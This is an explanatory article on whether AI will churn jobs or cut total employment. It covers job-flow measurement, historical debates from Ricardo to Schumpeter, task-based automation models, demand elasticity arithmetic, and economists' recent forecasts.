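# Does AI Churn Jobs or Cut Them? Job Creation, Job Destruction and Net Employment

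## Gross job flows, net change and employment levels

Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over work that people now do and create new kinds of work, so some employers may cut jobs while others add them. Many economists therefore expect AI to cause a lot of movement between jobs but have little effect on how many people have one. They point to new work in developing, selling, installing and repairing AI systems, among other sources of demand for labour. Other economists expect job losses to exceed gains, and a third group sees little effect of either kind so far. It is arithmetically possible for a technology to destroy and create jobs on a large scale while the share of people in work stays about the same. The US economy did something similar every quarter long before the current wave of AI.

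### Jobs created, jobs destroyed and the difference

*Job creation* is the number of jobs added at opening and growing workplaces over a period, and *job destruction* is the number lost at closing and shrinking ones. Together they are called *gross job flows*. Creation minus destruction is the *net employment change*. *Churn* is a looser word for the movement of jobs and workers between employers, occupations and industries, whatever the net change. In this debate, *turbulence* means churn high enough to disrupt many workers while total employment changes little.

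Suppose a town starts the year with 1,000 jobs. Over the year, a call centre with 50 jobs closes and a bank cuts 30, while a hospital adds 45 and a new software company opens with 30. The town has lost 80 jobs and gained 75, so the net change is -5. Steven Davis and John Haltiwanger (1991), in *Gross Job Creation, Gross Job Destruction and Employment Reallocation*, call the sum of these losses and gains, 80 + 75 = 155, job reallocation. *Excess reallocation* is job reallocation minus the minimum needed to produce the net change, which here is 155 − 5 = 150. With C for creation and D for destruction, excess reallocation is C + D − |C − D|, which always equals twice the smaller of the two flows.

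Statisticians usually turn these numbers into rates by dividing them by the average of starting and ending employment, here 997.5. The town's destruction rate is then 8.0 percent, its creation rate 7.5 percent and its net change -0.5 percent.

High rates of job creation and destruction are ordinary. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2006), in *The Flow Approach to Labor Markets*, put both at an average of nearly 8 percent of US private sector employment per quarter, or about one job in twelve. The annual rates were about 14 percent, far less than four times the quarterly figure, because they leave out jobs that an employer cuts in spring and restores in autumn. Churn figures for different intervals are therefore not comparable. Both flows continue whether employment is growing or falling. According to Davis and Haltiwanger, US factories destroyed jobs equal to 6 percent of manufacturing employment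 in 1973, when that employment grew by 7 percent, and created jobs equal to 7 percent in 1975, when it fell by 10 percent.

The *employment level* is how much of the population works, usually measured by the employment-to-population ratio. If the town has 1,600 adults and each worker holds one job, the ratio falls from 62.5 to 62.2 percent. If the town had instead gained five jobs while its adult population grew to 1,620, the net change would be positive but the ratio would still fall, to 62.0 percent. Neither measure counts hours worked, so both stay the same if everyone keeps a job but works half a day less each week.

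### Positions and people

Job flows count positions created and destroyed, while *worker flows* count people hired and people who separate from their employer, including through quits, layoffs and retirements. Both give the same net change, since hires minus separations equals creation minus destruction. But worker flows are larger. In an example from Davis and colleagues, two people quit a business and it hires one replacement, which makes three worker movements and one destroyed job. In their US data, hires and separations were each more than twice as large as the job flows.

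Davis and Haltiwanger's method gives a range for how many people the town's 155 job changes affected. At the low end, 75 of the 80 people who lost jobs go straight into the 75 new ones, so only 80 people change employer or stop working. At the high end, all 80 stay out of work and the new jobs go to 75 people who had none, so 155 people are affected. Employment is 995 either way. A flat total is therefore compatible with a fairly painless reshuffle or with a group of displaced workers who never find another job.

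An employer can also destroy jobs without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies unfilled when people quit. If AI reduces the need for junior staff, the first sign may be a drop in hiring. Historically, though, attrition explains only part of job destruction. Davis and colleagues found that in the third quarter of 2001, 68 percent of US job destruction took place at workplaces that shrank by a tenth or more within the quarter, which is faster than normal attrition allows. Most cuts also lasted, with 81 percent of the jobs destroyed in one year still gone a year later in Davis and Haltiwanger's manufacturing data.

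### What the two main US series record

The main US source on job flows is Business Employment Dynamics, a quarterly series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds by linking each workplace's unemployment insurance records from one quarter to the next. The series covered 9.5 million private-sector workplaces in early 2025, according to the bureau's *Business Employment Dynamics Technical Note*. It excludes government, private households, the self-employed and most workers on small farms, and figures come out about seven months after the quarter ends.

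The main source for worker flows is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly survey of employers. It covers civilian government as well as private employers, and it separates quits from layoffs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* handbook, it too excludes the self-employed, farm workers and domestic workers, and it does not count transfers within a single location. In 2006 its sample also missed workplaces that opened or closed. Davis and colleagues calculated job flows of a little over 3 percent a quarter from JOLTS, compared with nearly 8 percent in the unemployment insurance records.

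Job flows exclude changes inside a workplace whose headcount stays constant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* page. This exclusion matters a good deal for AI. The table shows how the two sets of definitions apply to a publisher that starts using AI for translation, assuming nothing else at the firm changes.

| What the publisher does | Business Employment Dynamics | JOLTS |
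|---|---|---|
| Lays off ten translators | 10 jobs lost | 10 layoffs |
| Lays off ten translators and hires ten software engineers at the same site in the same quarter | No change | 10 layoffs, 10 hires |
| Retrains ten translators as software engineers at the same site | No change | No change |
| Stops commissioning ten freelance translators | No change | No change |

The last row is an important case. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a literature review by researchers at the International Labour Organisation and three universities, reports falls of 20 to 50 percent in demand on online freelance markets for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Neither official series would capture these falls, and neither records why a job ended, so any link to AI has to come from other evidence.

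### AI exposure, and three kinds of decline

Researchers usually link AI to employment using a measure of *AI exposure*, an estimate of the share of an occupation's or industry's tasks that AI could do or speed up. They rate lists of tasks with the help of experts, patent records or an AI model. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that exposure is higher in better-paid occupations, and that 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income ones.

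Exposure scores estimate what is technically feasible, not whether employers will adopt the technology, which depends on cost, law and other factors. They also don't show how adoption would affect workers. A high score could describe a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine or a pilot working alongside an autopilot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that whether exposure helps or harms workers remains unclear. Most of the studies they reviewed cover losses and changes to existing jobs, few cover job creation, and they knew of none that systematically predicts new occupations. A list of exposed jobs therefore shows possible losses at best, and not the jobs AI might create.

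It is also easy to confuse three findings about AI and employment. A decline in an *occupation* means fewer people do a certain kind of work, such as bookkeeping, across all industries. The accounting industry could still grow in the same years by hiring advisers. A decline in an *industry* means fewer people work for a certain kind of employer, and those who leave may find work elsewhere. A decline in *total employment* means that gains did not make up for losses across all occupations and industries. Only the third finding contradicts the view that AI churns jobs without a net loss, since the first two are expected under that view.

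Studies that compare more exposed with less exposed workers are also easy to misread, because they estimate a *relative effect*. If employment grows by 1 percent in exposed occupations and by 3 percent in the rest, the relative effect is minus 2 percentage points, even though employment grew in both groups. The gap could arise because AI slowed growth in the exposed group, because it raised growth in the other group, or because of something else.

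### From Ricardo to the measurement of churn

The argument is more than two centuries old. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) cites James Steuart, who wrote in 1767 that machines would leave people idle only if introduced very suddenly, and then only temporarily. Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he wished never to see machines such as saw mills, because he thought they would deprive thousands of useful work.

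The English economist David Ricardo held both positions in turn. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he recalls his earlier view, which is close to the modern case for churn without net loss. He gives the example of a machine that lets the same workers make four times as many stockings when demand for stockings only doubles. Some stocking makers lose their jobs, but the capital that employed them still exists, and its owners will use it to make something else that people want, so total demand for labour does not fall.

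In a chapter added to the third edition in 1821, Ricardo withdrew the conclusion as far as workers were concerned. In his counterexample, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and necessaries. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. The rest produce only £7,500 worth, and after he takes his usual £2,000 profit he has £5,500 left for next year's wages. He is as rich as before, since he now owns a machine worth £7,500, but he can pay for less than half the labour. Ricardo assumed a sudden invention to make the example clear, but he expected real ones to come gradually, with growing savings eventually restoring the demand for workers. The economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted this as one of only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of wages.

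Most economists of the period were more confident than Ricardo, for several reasons. One was that somebody has to build the machines. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, quoted in the survey *Innovation Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, held that this work would occupy the people the machines displaced. Another was that machines make goods cheaper, so people buy more of them or have money left for other things, and somebody has to produce the additional goods and services.

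Karl Marx called these arguments the theory of compensation and attacked them in *Capital Volume One*. He imagines a carpet maker who replaces 50 workers, paid £1,500 a year in total, with a machine that costs £1,500. The machine's builders cannot receive the whole £1,500 in wages, because part of the price pays for materials and part is their employer's profit. The machine also lasts for years, while the carpet workers needed wages every year. So building machines cannot by itself make up for the jobs the machines replace. The same objection applies to the claim that AI development alone will absorb the workers AI displaces.

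Marx accepted that employment could rise elsewhere. If power looms make 400,000 yards of cloth with fewer weavers than once made 100,000 by hand, weaving loses jobs, but the trades that supply the yarn must grow fourfold. He gave less weight to wholly new industries. Using the 1861 census of England and Wales, he counted a total of 94,145 people in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, a little over 1 percent of his estimate of the working population, and judged their place in the economy far from important.

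That judgment looks poor in hindsight. Mokyr and colleagues argue that the new machinery raised demand for mechanics, factory supervisors and accountants, and that new products mattered even more because they created whole sectors that economists of the time had not foreseen. In their account, large-scale technological unemployment did not occur, though handloom weavers lost their trade within about a generation. Marco Vivarelli is more guarded in *Innovation and Employment*, a survey of the theory and evidence. He concludes that compensation always operates, but that nobody can assume in advance that it will be complete.

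In the twentieth century, the emphasis moved from machines to the turnover of whole businesses, which the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction" in 1942. Econlib's *Creative Destruction* entry reprints his description of an economy "incessantly destroying the old one, incessantly creating a new one". The term is now common in writing about AI, and *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) calls AI the latest wave of creative destruction.

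Schumpeter described the process but did not measure it. Davis and Haltiwanger measured it for US manufacturing, using records of 160,000 factories from 1972 to 1986. On average, factories created jobs equal to 9.2 percent of employment each year and destroyed jobs equal to 11.3 percent. Their work, and a 1996 book with Scott Schuh, supplied the concepts for the official job-flow series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics*. The series first appeared in September 2003, according to the programme's handbook.

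Davis and Haltiwanger's findings complicate the picture of AI moving jobs from declining industries to growing ones. When they divided manufacturing into 450 narrow industries, shifts of employment between those industries accounted for only 12 percent of excess reallocation, so most of the churn took place among factories in the same industry. They also doubted that new technology alone could explain the churn. If modern factories were replacing outdated ones, closures should eliminate a larger share of jobs at older factories, but earlier research had found that they eliminated a smaller share. Davis and Haltiwanger still left room for technology to play a large part. But because other causes create and destroy millions of jobs every year, only a change in those flows, or in which workers they affect, could be evidence of AI's effect.

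## The case that AI brings churn without lasting net job loss

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and lasting longer. He is also reasonably confident that AI will cause large gross disruption, with big and sometimes rapid shifts in employment across occupations and industries. He expects this to be very unpleasant for many workers, who may face pay cuts and costly moves, even if total employment hardly changes.

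Berger expects the process to take years, and probably decades, as "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions". He also expects more upheaval within occupations than between them. Job-flow statistics don't capture changes within occupations, so if he is right, they could stay fairly stable while many people's work changes. He advises against trusting any high-confidence forecast in this area, including his own.

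Berger's main argument against mass unemployment is about demand. Some people predict that AI will bring very fast growth and mass unemployment together, and he asks what the extra output would be for. Both could still happen, since a small group of owners could buy much of the output, or firms could use it to build more AI. But anyone who predicts both needs to explain where the demand would come from.

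The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, made a much stronger claim in November 2025, that technology has no real effect on total employment and that outside recessions there will always be as many jobs as workers. In its account, automation raises productivity and therefore incomes, and people spend the extra income on things like restaurant meals, personal trainers and home renovation, which require workers to provide them. This is the nineteenth-century argument that cheaper goods leave people with money for other things. ITIF adds that the share of US jobs lost each quarter has trended down for 30 years, excluding the pandemic.

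That trend only weakly supports the claim. The data end in 2024, and a low rate of job loss shows that churn is low, but not that new jobs make up for the lost ones. The numbers of jobs and workers could also match while the employment-to-population ratio falls, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as part of the labour force.

Economics writer Noah Smith relies more on what has happened so far. In "AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs", a September 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, he notes that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in work is close to its record high. Tariffs and the Iran war should have pushed it down, so he suggests that AI may be helping to keep it up. Software developers' share of employment has risen even though AI now writes much of their code, and he reports that about as many translators are working as in 2022. He also cites a Census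 Bureau survey of firms that use AI, in which 44 percent said it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10 percent said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Most firms in the survey reported no change in headcount, and more of the rest reported an increase than a decrease.

Smith concedes that the survey counts companies, not jobs. This is a serious limitation, because one large employer's cuts can outweigh small additions at many others, and a firm that grows by using AI may take customers from rivals that then shrink. His translator figure also fits poorly with the fall in online freelance demand for translation that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported, and employment counts may miss much of that fall.

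The effects so far are small partly because most jobs contain many tasks. In *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026), Matt Robinson recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said about ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with regulatory clearance, and radiologists are in higher demand than before. Besides reading scans, they check findings against patient histories, decide how urgent a case is and sign the report. Radiology shows that AI can take over tasks without eliminating the occupation, but not that AI raised demand for radiologists, since an ageing population also needs more scans.

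### How automation can raise or lower demand for labour

The argument usually follows the task framework of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Smith quotes. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a range of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can do. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing and transport.

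They order the tasks from N − 1 to N by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. Capital does the tasks below a point I, the current limit of automation, and people do those above it. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income is N − I, so if N is 10 and I is 9.4, workers receive 60 percent.

Total demand for labour then follows from an identity:

wage bill = value added × labour share

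The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour, and value added is the value of output minus the cost of inputs bought from other firms. Suppose value added is 100 and the wage bill is 60. A new technology moves I from 9.4 to 9.46, and the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent. This is the *displacement effect*, and on its own it would cut the wage bill to 54. But firms automate because it is cheaper, so output grows, and with it the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *productivity effect*. The wage bill rises only if value added grows proportionally more than the labour share shrinks, which here means by more than 11 percent.

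New tasks make that easier. If people take on new work that they do better than machines, N rises, say to 10.03, and the labour share recovers to 57 percent. This is the *reinstatement effect*. Value added then has to grow by only a little over 5 percent to bring the wage bill back to 60. In the model, automation can raise or lower labour demand, while new tasks for people always raise it.

Excellent automation threatens workers less than mediocre automation because the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that replace people while barely lowering costs "so-so technologies", and give automated customer service as an example. By the same logic, automation does more for labour demand where workers are scarce and expensive, which may be why it seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United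 States.

Automation in one industry can also shift activity to others, which is called a *composition effect*. As American farms mechanised between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33 to 17 percent. Activity moved into industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, and total demand for labour grew.

The table gives Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of these effects in the US private sector since the Second World War, in percent per year.

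| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of wage bill per head of population | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

The forty years before 1987 look like churn without net loss. Automation displaced a good deal of work, and new tasks created almost exactly as much. Over the next thirty years, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, which reduced labour demand by about 10 percent in total. Those who expect churn can therefore cite the earlier period as proof that new tasks can offset automation, but the later period suggests that nothing guarantees they will.

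Acemoglu and Restrepo, however, inferred displacement and reinstatement from changes in each industry's labour share, without observing the tasks themselves. They removed the changes that wages and capital costs could explain, then counted the remaining falls as displacement and the remaining rises as reinstatement. Their estimates would therefore include the effects of anything else that moves the labour share, such as a change in firms' market power. Restrepo's later review, *Automation*, finds wide qualitative support for the predictions of task models, which is a weaker claim than support for these particular magnitudes.

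The framework also doesn't determine how much of a change in the wage bill comes from jobs and how much from pay. A rising wage bill could mean more people in work or the same people earning more.

### New job titles since 1940

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new work more directly in *New Frontiers*. The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their occupation in their own words and classifies the answers with an index of tens of thousands of job titles. When a new title turns up often enough, the bureau adds it to the index. The researchers compared successive editions and discarded titles that merely reworded old ones. The remaining additions include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and wind turbine technician (2010). They estimate that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in titles added since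 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work.

The 60 percent is approximate because the bureau does not report how many people hold each title. If 40 percent of the titles within an occupation were new, Autor and colleagues assigned 40 percent of its workers to new work. When they checked this method against individual records from 1940, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. The method may therefore overstate new work in occupations where the index grew quickly. A new title can also describe an old activity that became common, as with "sommelier", which entered the index in 2010. So although the finding does not mean that 60 percent of workers would have had no job without the new titles, it makes it hard to argue that the economy has a fixed set of jobs that machines can gradually take over.

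*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), a follow-up by the same team of Autor, Chin and colleagues, uses individuals' own job descriptions. It found that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–23 held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary, *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026). This estimate covers a shorter period than the earlier one, so the two don't conflict, but it is probably the more reliable. Workers in new titles also earned about 1.8 percent more than similar workers in older ones, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026). The premium was about 4.7 percent for titles from 2000 to 2018 and had disappeared for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think new work pays more because it requires scarce expertise, and that the premium fades as more people acquire it.

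In the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations to distinguish augmentation from automation. *Augmentation* improves or extends what an occupation produces, as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails did for nail technicians. *Automation* does the workers' tasks for them, as an automatic mail-processing machine patented in 1976 did for mail handlers. Augmentation predicted where new job titles appeared, and employment grew in the occupations exposed to it. Automation did not predict new titles, and it reduced employment in exposed occupations, apparently by more after 1980. On this evidence, AI will create new work to the extent that it lets occupations offer something they could not offer before.

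Reinstatement may also come slowly. Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Restrepo traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements, in a study that NBER summarises. The number of jobs associated with a technology peaked 35 years after its introduction. If AI follows that pattern, displacement could far exceed reinstatement for a long time, even if the two eventually balance.

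### Why AI itself creates work

Some new work comes from AI directly, because people have to develop, sell, install and maintain it. Factory machinery created jobs for mechanics, and computers later created jobs for programmers, database designers and security specialists, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. For AI, Smith quotes *The Economist* on engineers who build the models, annotators who label data and judge answers, "forward-deployed" engineers who adapt models for particular customers, and heads of AI who decide what a company should do with them. *The Economist* estimates that AI has created around 1 million US jobs so far, including construction and other work on data centres.

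These kinds of work grow for different reasons. A company develops a model only once, however many people use it, so a fairly small workforce can serve a very large market. Sales and installation work grows with the number of customers, since each has its own data, older software and legal duties. Repair and maintenance work grows with the amount of equipment in use and lasts as long as the equipment does, whereas data centre construction work ends when the building is finished. Job counts during an installation boom may therefore overstate how many jobs AI will support once most customers have it.

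As in Marx's carpet-maker example, jobs at suppliers cannot replace all the jobs that AI removes, at least when firms buy AI to cut costs. If a firm saves 60 on wages and pays 20 for the AI, that 20 can support at most a third of the lost work at the same rate of pay. The rest has to come from customers who buy more of the service because it is cheaper, or who spend their savings on something else. The case for stable employment therefore depends mostly on demand.

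### What happens when the price falls

The *price elasticity of demand*, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses it to derive a rule for how productivity affects employment in an industry where labour is the only cost. Let w be the wage, A the output per unit of labour and D(p) the quantity that customers buy at price p. Competition sets the price at p = w/A, and the industry needs L = D(p)/A units of labour. If A rises by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent and sales rise by ε percent, but each unit of output needs 1 percent less labour. Employment therefore changes by about ε − 1 percent, so jobs grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

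Because AI costs money, demand must respond more strongly to lower prices for employment to hold up. Suppose a service needs 100 units of labour, each costing 1, and has no other costs. AI cuts the labour needed for the same output to 40 but adds AI costs of 20, so the cost of that output falls from 100 to 60. If the price falls in proportion and the price elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, output is multiplied by (1/0.6)^ε and labour demand becomes 40 × (1/0.6)^ε. The rounded results below start from an output of 100.

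| Elasticity | Output | Labour | Paid to AI suppliers | Customers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 52 | 26 | 77 |
| 1 | 167 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| 1.8 | 251 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 278 | 111 | 56 | 167 |

Labour demand breaks even at an elasticity of about 1.8 instead of 1, because labour per unit falls by 60 percent while the price falls by only 40 percent. Cheaper AI lowers this threshold. If the AI cost 5 per unit instead of 20, break-even would be about 1.15. If it cost 40, it would be a so-so technology, saving the same labour but cutting the price by only 20 percent, and break-even would be above 4.

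At an elasticity of 1, customers spend as much as before, but a third of that spending now goes to AI suppliers. That third supports jobs directly only where it becomes wages, for the suppliers' engineers or for people who make chips and run power stations. If half of it became wages at the same rate of pay, total labour would fall from 100 units to about 83. The rest becomes profit or payments for equipment and land, and supports further jobs only if the recipients spend it on things that people produce.

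The other rows show why we can't judge the effect on total employment from one service. At an elasticity of 0.5, the service loses almost half its labour, but customers save 23 that they can spend elsewhere. ITIF expects that spending to bring the jobs back. At an elasticity of 2, the service adds workers, but customers spend 67 more on it and must spend less on other things unless their incomes have risen.

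Demand elasticities also change over time. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment in the industry grew. Its successor, broadwoven textiles, had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but 16,000 in 2011, partly because of trade. Bessen explains the reversal by supposing that people value some uses of cloth more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy only essential clothing. As the price falls, they add less pressing uses, such as draperies, until they have most of what they want and further price cuts increase sales only slightly. He finds that employment in steel and car making also rose and then fell while productivity kept improving.

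### What the case depends on

For AI to add jobs in the occupations it changes, demand for many of the services involved would have to grow enough to outweigh the labour saved, as demand for cotton cloth did in the nineteenth century. This may be happening in software, where developers are a growing share of employment while the cost of writing code falls. It probably won't happen in payroll processing, because a company needs to run its payroll only once a month however cheap that becomes. Demand could still come from elsewhere. Smith adds that productive industries can offer more variety, as General Motors did when it overtook Ford with more models and colours, and that people buy more as a result. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presents the economist Alex Imas's argument that richer people shift their spending towards services where the human element matters, such as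 tutors who know their children or doctors who make house calls. It is not yet known whether this "relational sector" can employ large numbers of former office workers at similar pay.

The case also depends on people being better than AI at the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo include this condition in their definition of the reinstatement effect, and they note that technology also creates new tasks in which machines have the advantage. In their model, if AI learns new tasks as quickly as they appear, the labour share does not recover. Smith doubts this will happen. He thinks AI would have to act much more independently to replace people wholesale, that this would make it less reliable from a human point of view, and that people will therefore always have work keeping AI agents on track. He still expects AI to replace most of the work in many occupations eventually, and says nobody knows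 whether the present situation can last.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. His wider framework treats AI as a normal technology but makes an explicit exception for a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Past elasticities and job titles would be a poor guide after such a break, so someone who thinks one is close has good reason to discount much of the historical evidence.

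Workers also have to be able to get the new jobs. According to the MIT Stone Center, people under 30 are the most likely to be in new work and people aged 55 to 64 the least, and recent new work for people without a degree is mostly in lower-paid health and personal services. If many older workers who lose their jobs leave the labour force, the employment-to-population ratio stays lower until younger workers replace them.

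Finally, total spending has to keep up with what the economy can produce. Higher productivity raises that capacity, but people who lose their jobs may cut their spending sooner than the people who gain from AI increase theirs. ITIF's rule excludes recessions, which matters a lot if rapid automation could help cause one. A central bank can respond by lowering interest rates, and a government can cut taxes or spend more. These tools have limits. The US Federal Reserve already had its main interest rate near zero in 2009–13, Berger's benchmark period for mass unemployment. Governments can also create new kinds of work more directly. In 1950, the share of employment in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in US counties where the government had commissioned large factories during the Second World War than in similar counties without them, although there had been no difference in 1940.

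## The case that job losses will outrun new jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose framework supplies much of the reasoning for churn without net loss, both expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. They said so in *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal feature from June with answers from 16 economists. *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, by the economist Bharat Chandar, reports that five of them expected net job loss (Chandar himself, Acemoglu, Restrepo, Rebecca Henderson and Justin Wolfers), eight expected no change and two expected growth. The remaining economist seems not to have answered the question. David Autor, who measured how much work is in new job titles, was also on the panel, according to MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), but was not one of the five.

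All 15 expected AI to raise productivity. The five who forecast job loss also thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them, and expected it to reduce demand for white-collar jobs. Chandar suspects the eight who answered "no change" meant a very small change or a very uncertain one.

Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) recounts that economists had often dismissed forecasts of job loss. A May poll described in Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) suggests that by mid-2026 they were more unsure than dismissive. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that in July nearly 2,000 people, including the economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, signed a statement that named "large-scale job displacement" among the possible risks of the next ten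 years. But people who expect churn without net loss also expect displacement, so signing the statement does not imply expecting fewer jobs overall.

Economists who expect fewer jobs give different reasons. One is that sudden shocks do lasting damage in the places they hit. Another is that AI will do both the new tasks and the old ones. Chandar's reason is that people will become rich enough to work less.

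### Shocks too fast to absorb

The speed of job cuts matters because employers can make slow cuts without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Suppose an occupation employs 1 million people, and 4 percent of them retire or move on each year. If AI cuts the number of workers needed by 40 percent over about twelve and a half years, these departures cover the whole reduction. If the same cut takes three years, they cover only about 115,000 of the 400,000 jobs, and the other 285,000 people have to look for new work at about the same time.

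Their chances are worse if they also live in the same place and compete for the same few vacancies. Chandar cites Danny Yagan's finding that people and regions more exposed to the Great Recession suffered larger and longer-lasting harm. He adds that other economists have found similar damage from the automation of routine work, industrial robots and import competition. Acemoglu and Restrepo did much of the research on robots, which may be part of why they are pessimistic about AI.

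Acemoglu has also expected AI to add little to productivity. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise his 2024 estimate that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. He concluded that most exposed tasks were of low value or were ones AI could not yet do reliably. On that estimate, AI would be one of the so-so technologies that displace workers but save little money, so someone can be pessimistic about jobs without believing that AI will be very powerful. The estimate is dated, though, because AI can now do much that it could not do in 2024.

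*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), calculates how different paces of AI would affect unemployment between 2026 and 2030. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, and the people it displaces have to search for jobs in other occupations. With modest change, unemployment is a tenth of a percentage point higher by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios assume a pace of AI and don't show which pace is likely.

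The extreme scenario also shows why a rising wage bill doesn't guarantee jobs. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so output has to grow by a third to keep the wage bill constant. At the 15 percent annual growth the scenario reaches, that takes just over two years. Total demand for labour could recover quickly while many cognitive workers remained out of work, because the demand would be for other kinds of work.

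Evidence from hard-hit places compares them with less affected ones, so it doesn't show that national employment falls. AI might also spread its damage more evenly than earlier shocks did, since exposure is higher in better-paid office work, and few towns depend on a single office employer the way some depended on a steel mill. This would help local economies more than individual workers, because accountants everywhere could be looking for other work at the same time.

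Chandar treats such damage as a short-run problem, though possibly a severe one. But for someone who gives up looking for work at 50, it can last about 15 years.

### When AI can do the new tasks too

The reinstatement effect lasts only while people do the new tasks better than machines. With earlier machines, that was usually a long time. A power loom could weave but not keep the mill's accounts, so a new task stayed with people until somebody built another machine for it. A general-purpose AI system may be able to attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it.

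Suppose 100 new tasks appear every year, each needing the same amount of labour. If people keep each one for 30 years, they have 3,000 new tasks to do at any time. If AI takes over each one after three years, they have only 300. New tasks would appear just as fast but provide a tenth as much work.

AI is already capable enough to make net job loss a practical question in some kinds of office work. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35 staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. This is his own judgement, and he admits to offering almost no data. He also distinguishes reproducing what the staff did from deciding what such a staff should do in future, and any new tasks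 would come from those decisions. Furman contributed to the Journal's panel but was not among the five who forecast net job loss.

In the extreme case, AI can do all work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence (2026)* describes a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and output growth rises from about 2 percent a year to 18 percent. Wages collapse during the transition, and afterwards labour and capital are perfect substitutes, so a worker can earn only what a machine would earn for the same work.

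Even if AI is better than people at everything, people may still have work as long as AI is scarce. Economists call the reason *comparative advantage*: it makes sense to use scarce AI where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Suppose an AI system writes a report in one hour and a person takes four. If chips are scarce and drug companies will pay $300 for an hour of the system's time, a client saves money by hiring a person at anything below $75 an hour. If chips become plentiful and an hour of the system's time costs $2, the person has to accept less than 50 cents an hour.

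Comparative advantage means that people will have useful work to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If wages fall below some level, people would rather not work, or minimum-wage laws stop employers from hiring them, and the result is net job loss.

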